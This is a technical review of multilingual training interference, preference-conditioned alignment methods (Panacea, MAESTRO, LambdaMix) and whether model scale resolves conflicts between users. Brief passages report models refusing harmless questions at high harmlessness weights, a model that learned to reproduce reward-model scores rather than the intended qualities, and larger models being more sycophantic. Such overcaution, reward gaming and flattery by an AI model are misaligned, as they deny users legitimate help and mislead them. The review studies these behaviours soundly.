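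Longpre and colleagues found that multilingual training affected languages unevenly in the UniMax models too. For English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, they compared how much computation multilingual and single-language training needed to reach the same loss. All six languages needed more in the multilingual model, and the increase was largest for English, even though English had by far the largest share of the training. They conclude that English gains less from other languages than those languages gain from English. Data from other languages is also less needed for English, which has 2.8 trillion tokens in their collection compared with 770 million for Swahili.

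A language with plenty of text may therefore be better served by its own model. Longpre and colleagues compared training a 2-billion-parameter model for one language from scratch with continuing from the shared UniMax model. Continuing was better for short training runs, but starting from scratch became better after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Training on even 144 billion tokens of Swahili would require repeating all the Swahili text almost 190 times. The comparison also leaves out the trillion tokens used to train the shared model.

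### Whether capacity or data causes the harm

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, propose a much simpler account of competition. They trained more than 100 models on 23 languages from five language families. They concluded that a family's loss depends on model size, the total amount of data and the family's own share of it, regardless of which other families make up the rest. If so, adding Romance languages to the mix affects the loss on Slavic languages only by reducing their share of the data. The best shares they found with 85-million-parameter models also worked well at 1.2 billion parameters, so a developer could choose the shares for a large model by training smaller ones.

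Other evidence suggests that language families do affect each other. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) describes two models of equal size trained on mixtures of Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, three languages from different families. The models had clearly different losses in Chinese, although the total amount of text was the same. Longpre and colleagues tested how well formulas predict the loss for language mixtures not used to fit them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The formula from He and colleagues scored 0.70. The ATLAS formula scored 0.82 with separate effects for the main other languages in the mixture and 0.66 without them.

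Foroutan and colleagues question whether adding languages does any harm in larger models. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural shares, the loss in English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. The average loss in the original non-English languages hardly changed either.

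With a sampling temperature of 3.3, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and loss in the other languages rose by up to 0.1. Foroutan and colleagues attribute these increases to the noisy text of small languages, which is repeated more often at a high temperature. The increases were smaller when the larger languages kept the same amount of text, so part of the harm also came from taking text away from those languages.

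The result at natural shares is weaker than it looks, because the additional languages make up so little of the training text that going from 25 languages to 400 adds little competition. The test shows that a developer can include them without hurting speakers of other languages, but not that the model serves the speakers of the added languages well.

Foroutan and colleagues also introduced the languages in stages. Each time new languages were added, the loss in the earlier ones jumped and then recovered. The order had almost no effect on the final loss in most languages. English did better when it came first, but mainly because it then got more training in total.

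DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, makes the strongest case against the capacity explanation. Its paper *ÜberWeb: Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) argues that the curse results from correctable flaws in the training data. Its researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models, each on equal amounts of English and one of 13 other languages. When they improved only the English text, results improved in 12 of the 13 other languages, and the average gain across all 13 was 3.9%. When they improved the text in both languages, the average gain was 16.9%.

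Both comparisons start from public datasets that other researchers had already filtered heavily, so the gains from further work on the data are impressive. But the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the experiments don't test it directly. Each of these models learned only two languages, with no single-language models for comparison. The company's methods also include generating new text as well as removing bad data. The results show that better data helps, which can be true whether or not languages compete for capacity.

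Several studies from 2026 again suggest that limited model capacity causes interference between languages. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tests models that read text as images and so have no vocabulary to share. Adding languages lowered performance on the original four on all five benchmarks, even though each language kept the same amount of data and computation. Languages in a familiar script did as much harm as languages in new scripts. A larger model trained on all the languages recovered the losses and got the best results on every benchmark. Neither a crowded vocabulary nor less text per language can explain this pattern.

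Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, compared models' representations of words with several meanings, such as "bank", with people's judgements of how closely related two uses of a word are. In both English and Spanish, multilingual models did worse than single-language models of the same type. They also used the available directions in their internal representations less evenly, paid less attention to the words that settle the meaning, and split words into more pieces. Together, these three measures statistically accounted for the whole multilingual penalty, but this correlation does not prove that any of them causes the errors.

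In Rahbar's tiny networks for correcting informal spelling, the number of training languages that gave the best performance on a given language averaged only 2.5. With twelve languages, performance was about 40% lower, or 52% lower when the total amount of data stayed fixed. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that in the much larger Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models, adding languages during later training mostly helped or made no difference. Performance clearly declined only when the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained to call software tools.

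Most of these results are consistent with the idea that adding languages does harm mainly when a model is small for its data, or when the new text replaces better or more relevant text. How much capacity each extra language should need is less certain. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that one kind of capacity need grow only logarithmically with the number of languages. Developers can give each language some parameters of its own.

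### How languages differ from conflicting preferences

The language of a request is usually obvious from the request itself, but the two readers who want summaries of different lengths send identical requests. Shaham and colleagues ended the interference with Spanish by using a larger model, but a larger model would not help the two readers unless its input also identified which of them was asking.

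Speakers of different languages also don't disagree about what a good answer is. Training a model to translate correctly into Spanish may use some capacity and training that could have gone to Czech, but it doesn't otherwise harm Czech speakers. People who disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be, however, can want opposite answers to the same request. Per-language losses reflect almost none of this conflict, because each language has its own test text.

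Users' preferences can conflict within a single language. Someone in Mexico may want the English word "computer" translated as "computadora", while someone in Spain wants "ordenador". If a user asks only for Spanish, the request doesn't indicate which word they want, and the model will probably use the one from the variety with more training text.

Studies of languages provide little evidence about what happens when preferences conflict, and they are also likely to overstate how much capacity a model needs to serve people with different preferences. A new language brings thousands of words and its own grammar, all of which the model has to store. Two English speakers who disagree about tone need the same vocabulary, grammar and facts, and may differ in only a few features.

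## Training one model to follow each user's stated preferences

Two users who differ mainly in the tone they like need nearly the same model, so a developer can try conditional training, which uses one set of parameters for both and includes each user's preferences in the input. Researchers often describe these preferences with a preference vector, a list of nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If the objectives are helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, $w = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ describes someone who cares most about helpfulness and little about humour. The weights express one person's priorities, not how much that person counts compared with others.

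For each objective, a reward model scores the answers. Let $J^{(m)}$ be the average score on objective $m$ when the model receives $w$. The result for a user with that vector is

$$J_w(\pi_\theta) = \sum_m w_m J^{(m)}(\pi_\theta),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, seen as a rule for choosing answers. The usual training goal, which Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) use in *Panacea*, is

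$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big].$$

Here $p$ is the distribution from which the developer draws preference vectors during training.

### How the sampled preferences act as weights

If $p$ assigns probability to only a few vectors, the goal is the weighted sum $\sum_w p(w)\, J_w(\pi_\theta)$. The probability $p(w)$ then determines how much the users who hold $w$ count in training, as their share of the data does in ordinary training. The developer chooses $p$, so it need not match how common each preference is among real users.

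A common choice for $p$ is the Dirichlet distribution, which has a concentration parameter for each objective. With two objectives of equal concentration $\alpha$, the density is proportional to $(w_1 w_2)^{\alpha-1}$. The table shows which users get most of the training.

| Concentration | One objective has a weight above 0.9 | Both weights are between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% of samples | 13% of samples |
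| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

Raising the concentration from 0.5 to 5 cuts the training weight of people who care almost entirely about one objective by a factor of about 230.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) shows how training on the average score can neglect a preference that is hard to serve. Suppose 10% of the sampled vectors are hard, and one model scores 0.1 higher than another on the easy vectors but 0.1 lower on the hard ones. Its average is 0.08 higher, so training selects it. Its average would still be higher even if it scored 0.5 lower on the hard vectors.

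### When the choice of preferences stops mattering

Let $V^*(w)$ be the best score that any parameters can achieve for a user with vector $w$. Suppose a single set of parameters, $\theta^*$, achieves $V^*(w)$ for every $w$ at once, a condition known as realizability. Then for any other parameters $\theta$ and any distribution $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_p\big[V^*(w)\big] = \mathbb{E}_p\big[J_w(\pi_{\theta^*})\big].$$

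The same parameters are therefore best whatever $p$ is, and no user has to give anything up for another. The developer only has to make sure that $p$ covers all the vectors. If it leaves some out, a model can do perfectly in training and still serve users with those vectors badly. Even under realizability, $p$ can affect which users the model serves well if training stops early.

Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the Pareto frontier for almost every preference. Their proof assumes realizability, which they consider easy to satisfy. But this assumption rules out competition for capacity, so the theorem cannot show that a real network avoids such competition.

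Lee and colleagues also consider near-realizability, a weaker condition in which one set of parameters comes within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*(w)$ for every $w$. A model that maximizes the average then falls short of $V^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. However, a few users may bear the whole shortfall, so the guarantee is much weaker for rare preferences than for common ones. Users whose preferences make up 10% of the samples could lose up to $10\varepsilon$ on average, and those whose preferences make up 1% could lose up to $100\varepsilon$.

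At the opposite extreme, the model ignores the preference in its input. The scores $J^{(m)}$ are then the same for everyone, and the training goal becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_m w_m J^{(m)}(\pi_\theta)\Big] = \sum_m \mu_m J^{(m)}(\pi_\theta), \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}_p[w].$$

If the model has not learned to use the preferences stated in its input, it treats all users alike. When 80% of the sampled users want only helpfulness and 20% want only humour, everyone gets the model that best suits a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, who may not exist. The same problem arises when users are indistinguishable, but here the input contains the information needed to tell them apart.

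Real models probably lie between these extremes. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Lee and colleagues calculate that a model that ignores $w$ needs a weaker penalty than a model trained for a single objective, because each objective has only part of the weight. Weakening the penalty improved their model's results, which fits the idea that it had only partly learned to follow preferences. This is weak evidence, because the weaker penalty also let the model move further from its starting point overall.

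### Target scores, adapters and weights in the prompt

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts target scores in the prompt instead of preference weights. Reward models score every answer in an existing dataset, and the developer adds the scores to that answer's prompt. Supervised training then teaches the model what an answer with, for example, high harmlessness and moderate helpfulness looks like.

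When someone uses the model, the developer has to convert that user's preference vector into target scores. With two objectives, an objective with a weight of at least 0.5 gets the highest score found in the data as its target, and an objective with a lower weight gets a proportionally lower target. On a scale from 0 to 1, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become targets of 1 and 0.4. The developer must know the range of each reward to do this conversion.

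In this method the dataset has the role of $p$. Most answers in it have moderate scores, and few are near the frontier, so the model trains on few of the answers users will ask for. Yang and colleagues therefore add a stage in which the model writes answers to ambitious targets. They discard the answers that fall below a threshold on every objective and train on the rest. The whole procedure took about 10% of the computing time needed to train separate models for different preferences.

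Panacea puts the preference into an adapter, a small set of added parameters that the developer trains while the main model stays fixed. In each adapted layer, it adds

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top + s \sum_{m} w_m\, u_{k+m} v_{k+m}^\top$$

to the matrix of parameters. Each product $u v^\top$ is one simple pattern of change to the layer. The patterns in the left-hand sum are the same for all users. Those on the right belong to one objective each, and the user's weight $w_m$, times a learned scale $s$, sets how strongly each pattern applies.

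A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Panacea reached better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than eleven models trained for one preference vector each. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning each objective helped the model learn the other. They also trained one model on ten objectives, such as being humorous, philosophical or concise. It did much better than a model made by averaging ten separately trained ones, but the test measured only how well each model predicted text in the ten styles. The original model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had written that text on request.

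*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) puts the weight of each objective in the prompt. In its method, MO-ODPO, the model writes two answers, and reward models score both on every objective. A step of direct preference optimization then trains the model to favor the answer with the higher weighted score.

Gupta and colleagues found that the best concentration for sampling preferences differed between their two tasks. On helpfulness and harmlessness, a low concentration gave a model that could be helpful or harmless but not balance the two. On summarization, a high concentration gave a model whose summaries had nearly the same scores whatever the weights. They conclude that a suitable concentration easily avoids these failures. The developer still has to find that concentration by trial and error for each set of objectives.

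### MAESTRO

MAESTRO (Lee et al., October 2026) is designed to avoid fixing $p$ in advance. It writes the preference into the prompt in plain words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and adds a short description of each objective. A Dirichlet sampler supplies the preferences, initially with a concentration of 1 for every objective, which makes all preference vectors equally likely.

At the start of each round, the model answers eight prompts with preferences from the current sampler. MAESTRO compares each answer with the other seven on every objective, which gives scores between 0 and 1, and combines the scores using the weights in that answer's prompt. It then updates the concentration $\alpha_i$ for each objective:

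$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta \hat g_i},$$

where $\hat g_i$ estimates how fast the average score would rise if $\alpha_i$ rose, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. If answers for people who put a high weight on humour tend to score below average, the concentration for humour goes up and such people appear more often in training.

The model next answers 64 prompts with preferences from the updated sampler, and reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters to raise the weighted rewards. Then a new round begins. Lee and colleagues call the sampler an adversary because it looks for preferences that lower the score, while training tries to raise it:

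$$\max_\theta\, \min_\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big].$$

This applies a softened form of the worst-group objective to preferences. Training on the single worst vector would make the target change abruptly whenever a different vector became the worst. Limits on the concentrations keep the sampler drawing from a range of similar preferences.

Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023. The table gives weighted rewards on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions, for eleven preference vectors from one extreme to the other. The computing time listed is for the harmlessness and helpfulness pair.

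| Method | Harmless and helpful: average | Harmless and helpful: worst-served preference | Humorous and helpful: average | Humorous and helpful: worst-served preference | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 9 |
| Best method that averages separate models | 1.12 | 0.41 | 1.23 | 0.67 | at least 19 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 20 |
| Panacea | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 20 |

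MAESTRO matched or exceeded the frontier of eleven separate models, which took 102 GPU hours to train. It raised both the average and the worst result, so it did not simply improve results for some users by worsening them for others. The rival models must have been below the frontier that one network of this size can reach.

To see how much the adversary contributed, Lee and colleagues also trained the same model with fixed concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5. On harmlessness and helpfulness, 5 was the best of the three, and the model covered as wide a range of trade-offs as MAESTRO, though with somewhat lower scores. On humour and helpfulness, 5 was the worst. It made the frontier collapse, and edge-heavy sampling with a concentration of 0.5 restored it. MAESTRO matched or beat all three settings on both pairs. A developer who tuned the concentration on the harmlessness pair and reused it for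 humour would therefore have served many users badly.

The comparisons with other methods are less certain. Lee and colleagues found no usable code for Panacea or MO-ODPO, so they wrote their own versions. Their MO-ODPO produced a collapsed frontier, but Gupta and colleagues had reported a well-spread one with a larger model and no adapters, so Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to their own setting rather than to the method. Their Panacea results may have suffered similarly.

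MAESTRO had little advantage where the objectives barely conflicted. For summaries of Reddit posts, Lee and colleagues used one reward model for quality and one for faithfulness to the post. The best averaging method scored higher than MAESTRO on the preference each served worst, and the two covered almost equally good ranges of trade-offs. With a different reward model for quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries for every preference. Even separately trained models differed only slightly in this setup, so users had hardly any trade-off to choose from.

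The training carried over to other objectives. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only its prompt, to ask for humour and helpfulness. They also tested the reverse. The range of trade-offs was four to five times as wide as with the same prompts before this training.

### LambdaMix

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, take a different approach. Their method, LambdaMix, published in November 2026, gives each objective its own adapter and mixes the adapters according to the preference vector. The parameters of a layer become

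$$W(w) = W_0 + c \sum_m w_m B_m A_m,$$

where $W_0$ is the fixed original matrix, $B_mA_m$ is the adapter for objective $m$, and $c$ is a constant. The same vector also weights the rewards. An answer written with 80% of the helpfulness adapter therefore earns a reward that depends 80% on helpfulness. Since every answer comes from a mixture, each adapter learns from all the objectives.

In LambdaMix, Karouzos and Aletras use a fixed schedule instead of an adversary. Training cycles through four weight vectors: two that each put all the weight on one objective, one with equal weights, and one drawn at random. The schedule first sets all four to equal weights, then moves them towards the extremes.

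Karouzos and Aletras compare methods by hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area, measured from a fixed reference point, of all score pairs that at least one available setting matches or beats on both objectives. On helpfulness and harmlessness with the model Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix reached 0.874, and a model given the preference weights in its prompt reached 0.776. Moving the preference from one extreme to the other changed average helpfulness by up to 1.93 points with LambdaMix and 0.30 with the prompt.

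On that task and on maths problems with formatting rules, LambdaMix also had a higher hypervolume than Panacea and the other methods that follow a stated preference in one jointly trained model. This was true for all four base models, but a method that routes requests among separately trained adapters did better than LambdaMix on both tasks with one of them, Olmo 3 7B. Karouzos and Aletras tested only the two largest models on a third task, rewriting comments to hide personal details. LambdaMix had the highest hypervolume on the larger one, Qwen3.6-27B, but on Qwen3.5-9B it came first only after they turned off the separate rescaling of each reward.

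They also tested whether the preference vector needed to set both the adapter mixture and the reward weights. When it set only the adapter mixture and the rewards had equal weights, average helpfulness changed by at most 0.12 points across preferences. When it set only the reward weights, average helpfulness changed by at most 0.14 points. In the second case, the model received no information about the preference during training, so it could learn only one compromise, as the formula with $\mu$ predicts.

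A third version kept both the mixture and the weights equal throughout training. It could hardly follow preferences, but its hypervolume was 0.820, higher than the prompt-based model's 0.776. Almost half of LambdaMix's advantage over that model may therefore be unrelated to following preferences. LambdaMix had two adapters, each the same size as the prompt-based model's single adapter, so it had 13.2 million trainable parameters instead of 6.6 million. Both methods trained on 32,000 answers.

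### Whether the two 2026 results conflict

Lee and colleagues conclude that a single model with the preference in its prompt can cover the trade-offs. Karouzos and Aletras find that prompts give weak control and adapters do better. The results do not contradict each other, because neither study tested the other's method. The studies also used different base models, datasets and reinforcement learning algorithms, so their scores are not directly comparable.

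The prompt-based model that performed worse than LambdaMix was also a weaker version of MAESTRO's design. It had no adversary, and its prompt listed the weights without explaining the objectives. When Lee and colleagues removed the explanations from MAESTRO's prompts, the model covered less of the range near the extremes. Their adapter also had eight times the rank of the prompt-based model's, and rank limits how complex a change an adapter can make.

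The two methods could work together, since MAESTRO selects which preferences the model trains on and LambdaMix lets the model act on them more directly. Lee and colleagues expect that additions that let a single model represent more would complement their method. A fair test would train both kinds of conditioning with the same number of parameters and the same sampler. Until someone runs that test, the evidence shows that both the sampling and the way the preference enters the model matter, but not which matters more.

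### Reward models, real users and rare preferences

All these studies measure how well a model serves a user by its scores on reward models, weighted by an assumed preference vector. No users set the weights and judged the answers. High scores do not always mean that users are well served, as Lee and colleagues found on a second dataset, HH-RLHF. At high harmlessness weights, the trained models refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while another harmlessness model penalized them.

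Rescoring the same answers with other reward models left MAESTRO ahead but put Rewards-in-Context far behind the methods that use reinforcement learning. The Rewards-in-Context model had learned to reproduce the scores of particular reward models rather than the qualities those scores were supposed to measure.

A preference vector also leaves out much of what people disagree about. Two users may both give humour a weight of 0.8 and find different things funny, but a single reward model for humour scores answers the same way for both. The same user may also want different things on different occasions, as Xie and colleagues point out. The weights are also hard to interpret because their effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If humour scores vary ten times as much as helpfulness scores, a request for equal weights mostly produces humour. Gupta and colleagues say that stated weights can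 guide a model's answers but cannot guarantee the result.

Another problem is that the minimax goal does not account for how many people hold each preference. Suppose 1% of users have hard preferences, and a change to the model raises their scores by 0.1 and lowers everyone else's by 0.1. The change counts as an improvement under the minimax goal because the worst-served preference improves, even though the average user's score falls by 0.098. MAESTRO limits how narrowly its sampler can focus, but those limits are not based on the real distribution of users. A developer who knew that distribution could limit how far the sampler departs from it.

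A low score can still be the best the model can achieve, because the best achievable score $V^*(w)$ is usually lower for a person who wants two conflicting things than for a person who wants only one. The adversary responds to the score rather than its gap from $V^*(w)$, so it can keep returning to balanced preferences that the model already serves as well as it can. Lee and colleagues report that it did concentrate on balanced preferences. This makes its success on humour and helpfulness somewhat puzzling, since fixed sampling around the centre failed there. Perhaps the model learned the extremes early, while the sampler was still nearly uniform.

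Some preferences may deserve no weight. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users can turn harmlessness down and get more dangerous answers, and they recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where necessary. A developer who leaves weight vectors with low harmlessness out of $p$ is deciding whose wishes the model should learn to follow. But the restriction also has to apply when people use the model, because a model trained to follow weights may also follow weights that were not used in training.

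## Whether a larger model removes the conflict between users

One argument is that these trade-offs will disappear as models grow. On this view, interference comes from limited capacity, and capacity grows with the number of parameters, so a large enough model will serve each user as well as a model trained for that user alone. In the earlier notation, $I_u$ would be zero or positive for every group.

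A larger model has more capacity, but insufficient capacity is only one cause of poor service. A larger model still cannot tell users apart when nothing in its input distinguishes them. When a group has too little data, even a model dedicated to that group performs poorly, so a shared model that matches it still serves the group badly.

The argument also leaves out two conditions. Training has to give the extra capacity to the groups that lack it, and the developer has to offer users the large model instead of a cheaper small one.

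### How feature overlap falls with width

Some interference comes from crosstalk between features whose vectors overlap, and a wider layer has more room to keep them apart. If a layer of width $m$ stores $\nu$ vectors of length 1, and $\nu$ is larger than $m$, then the largest overlap (dot product, ignoring its sign) between any two of them is at least

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}}.$$

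The harm from crosstalk grows with the square of the overlap. For 50,000 vectors, the lower limit on the squared overlap, $\kappa^2$, is about 0.00098 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00023 at a width of 4,000, so quadrupling the width cuts the limit to less than a quarter.

Liu and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the output layers of four model families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between the vectors of different tokens fell in inverse proportion to width. They also fitted the models' loss with the formula

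$$L = \frac{C}{m^{0.91}} + L_{\text{rest}}.$$

Doubling the width $m$ cuts the first term by about 47%. But in the Chinchilla models, a series built to study scaling, the number of parameters grew roughly as $m^{2.52}$, so doubling the width would take almost six times as many parameters. Increasing the width does not reduce $L_{\text{rest}}$, which includes the uncertainty in language itself and disagreement between users the model cannot tell apart.

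Rare features benefit less from a given width than common ones. In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, a network of width $m$ could give about the $m^2/2$ most frequent features vectors with small overlaps. The rest had weaker vectors and more crosstalk. Guo and colleagues found that the loss depended only weakly on width in networks too narrow to represent every feature. It fell in inverse proportion to width only once every feature had a vector. A modest increase in size may therefore do little for a group whose features the network has dropped.

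It is unclear how far this explains the improvement in real models. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the measurements concern the output layer and do not identify what lowers the loss in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues note that models above 70 billion parameters seem to grow mainly by adding layers, which would reduce overlaps less than adding width.

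### A proof that languages need little extra room

*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* provides the strongest theoretical support for the scale argument. Its August 2026 proof concerns how many dimensions a network needs to represent the same concepts in $L$ languages. It requires that concepts have the same order of similarity in every language, and that a word lie closer to its translations than to any word for another concept. All the points must also stay at least a fixed distance apart, so the network can't put "dog" and "Hund" in the same place.

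The proof gives each concept $c$ a vector $z_c$ of length 1 and each language $\ell$ a vector $u_\ell$ of length $r$, and joins the two lists of numbers end to end:

$$x_{c,\ell} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\,(z_c \oplus u_\ell).$$

"Dog" and "Hund" have the same first part but different second parts, which are their language vectors. The second part is the same for every German word, so the order of similarity between concepts within German is the same as in the original concept space. Translations stay close together if the language vectors point in fairly similar directions. The number of distinct directions within that range grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the extra dimensions needed for $L$ languages grow only as $\log L$, and thirty are enough for 7,000 languages.

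This assumes that all languages share one set of concepts with the same relations between them. Real languages have concepts of their own, which would need more room. The proof also covers only where the points can lie, not how many parameters are needed to store each language's words and grammar, or whether training will find such an arrangement.

In the accompanying experiments, the researchers trained small four-layer networks on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups, varying the amount of text, how they divided it and which languages they tested. In four set-ups, the similarities within languages and the alignment between translations both got worse as the number of languages grew. In the other four, the tested languages generally kept plenty of text. This suggests that a shortage of data caused much of the damage, at least in networks of this size.

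By analogy with languages, a network should need few dimensions to record that a user likes blunt answers. The analogy is limited because "dog" and "Hund" mean the same thing, whereas users with conflicting preferences want different outputs. The network also has to compute those outputs and infer from the input which user it is serving.

### Whether training weights stop mattering

If one set of parameters could serve every group as well as possible, which is the realizability condition, the weight given to each group in training would not affect the best solution. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) observed something similar. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, these weights strongly affected how many pictures the network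 labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost vanished.

Networks were trained nine times with each of 17 weightings, and the majority predictions for the different weightings agreed on an average of 82% of test pictures. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The effect of the weighting also faded in a language model trained to recognize paraphrases.

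The usual loss for such tasks explains why. Let $m$ now stand for an example's margin, or how far it lies on the correct side of the network's decision boundary, and let $s$ be the overall scale of the network's outputs. For a confident correct answer, the loss is close to $e^{-sm}$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-sm} = e^{-s\left(m - \frac{\ln w}{s}\right)}.$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by about $5.5/s$. Once the network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing $s$, which shrinks this reduction towards zero. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a more rigorous account.

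Developers can restore some of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters, which limits $s$, did so in part. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) instead uses a loss that falls as a power of the margin. With this loss, a weight changes the margin by a constant factor that remains as $s$ increases. In image tests with weighted classes, this loss gave higher accuracy than the usual one.

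Stopping training early also preserves the effect of loss weights. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. With ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only at step 183. When each digit's loss was weighted in inverse proportion to its number of examples, the network learned all the distinctions by about step 70. The network could eventually fit all the training examples either way, but a developer who stopped at step 100 would get much better results on the rare digits with the weights.

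These results support the scale argument less than they seem to. A network that fits every training example may still do badly on a small group's new examples, and adjusting the group weights no longer helps to fix this. The weights also lose their effect only if the network can fit every training example. No network can do this for groups A and B from earlier, who send the same input but want the outputs 0 and 1, so their weights still matter at any network size.

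Language models are also usually far from fitting all their training text, because the same opening words can continue in many ways. Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, found that training weights went on mattering as translation models grew. In a simplified form, the loss for language pair $u$ in a model with $N$ parameters is

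$$L_u = \beta_u N^{-\alpha} + L_{\infty,u}.$$

Changing a language pair's weight changed $\beta_u$ but not $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 and a lower weight raises $\beta_u$ by 20%. The part of the loss that extra parameters can reduce is then 20% higher at every model size, and the model needs about 1.8 times as many parameters to make up for the lower weight. Making the model ten times as large halves the gap in loss, but the gap does not reach zero at any finite size.

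A likely reason is that the weights affect how training divides capacity, as the equal-marginal-value rule predicts. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) builds a similar theory for text from different domains, in which raising a domain's weight makes its skills more important and so gives them more capacity. The best weights may also change with model size. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) describes a formula in which they change and a simpler one in which they stay fixed. The shares that He and colleagues chose with small models carried over to a larger one, so the change may be small.

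### Scarce data and hidden preferences

More parameters help only indirectly when a group has too little data, because they don't change the data term of the ATLAS formula. A large model may still do better for such a group because it can learn more from other groups' data, as the larger translation models did with Spanish. It may also retain a fact that a smaller model would lose. A pharmacist who asks about a rare drug could benefit in both ways, but the model can't recall a dose that wasn't in its training documents.

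When users seem indistinguishable, a larger model is most likely to help by detecting clues that a smaller one misses. For example, someone who writes "ordenador" probably wants the Spanish of Spain, even without saying so. Extra capacity alone cannot reduce the conflict between these users, but such clues can, because they help the model tell the users apart.

However, a larger model's better inference can make it worse for people whose writing is untypical of their group. Suppose the model learns to recognize half of group B from how they write, and never mistakes a member of A for one of them. The recognized half gets the output 1 and has no loss. Among everyone else, B's share falls from 20% to 11%, so the best single output under squared loss falls from 0.2 to 0.11. B's average loss drops from 0.64 to about 0.40, but the loss for its unrecognized members rises from 0.64 to 0.79.

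A model can also misuse what it infers about a user. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists several studies in which larger models were more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they seemed to want to hear. Inferring a user's opinions and repeating them back could look like good personalization in a test of preferences, even if it leaves the user worse informed.

### Conflicting objectives in larger models

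*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known evidence that size reduces conflict. It measured how much training a model to be helpful and harmless weakens its other abilities, a loss often called the alignment tax. Small models did worse on a range of language tests after this training, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when tested without worked examples.

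Bai and colleagues also measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness directly, by training reward models on 42,000 comparisons and varying the mix of the two kinds of data in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, so the two objectives conflicted strongly. With mixed data, larger models did better on both and were less sensitive to the exact mix. In another test, raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

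Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, the result fits the scale argument well, but only for conflicts that the request can resolve. A model can tell from the request whether it is being asked to help bake bread or rob a bank. But two users who disagree about how blunt baking advice should be may ask the same question, so the request doesn't show which style each prefers.

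Other aspects of alignment do not all change with model size in the same way. In a survey, Canale notes that most of the comparisons cover only two to five sizes within one model family. In Canale's own tests on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the computation needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size, but the computation needed to correct expressed risky attitudes grew as $N^{0.48}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model 100 times as large therefore needed about nine times as much computation to correct those attitudes.

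### Minority preferences by model size

Few studies have measured how well models of different sizes follow users' preferences, and even fewer have measured this for minorities. A direct test of the scale argument would require comparing a shared model with dedicated models at several sizes, and none of the studies below does this.

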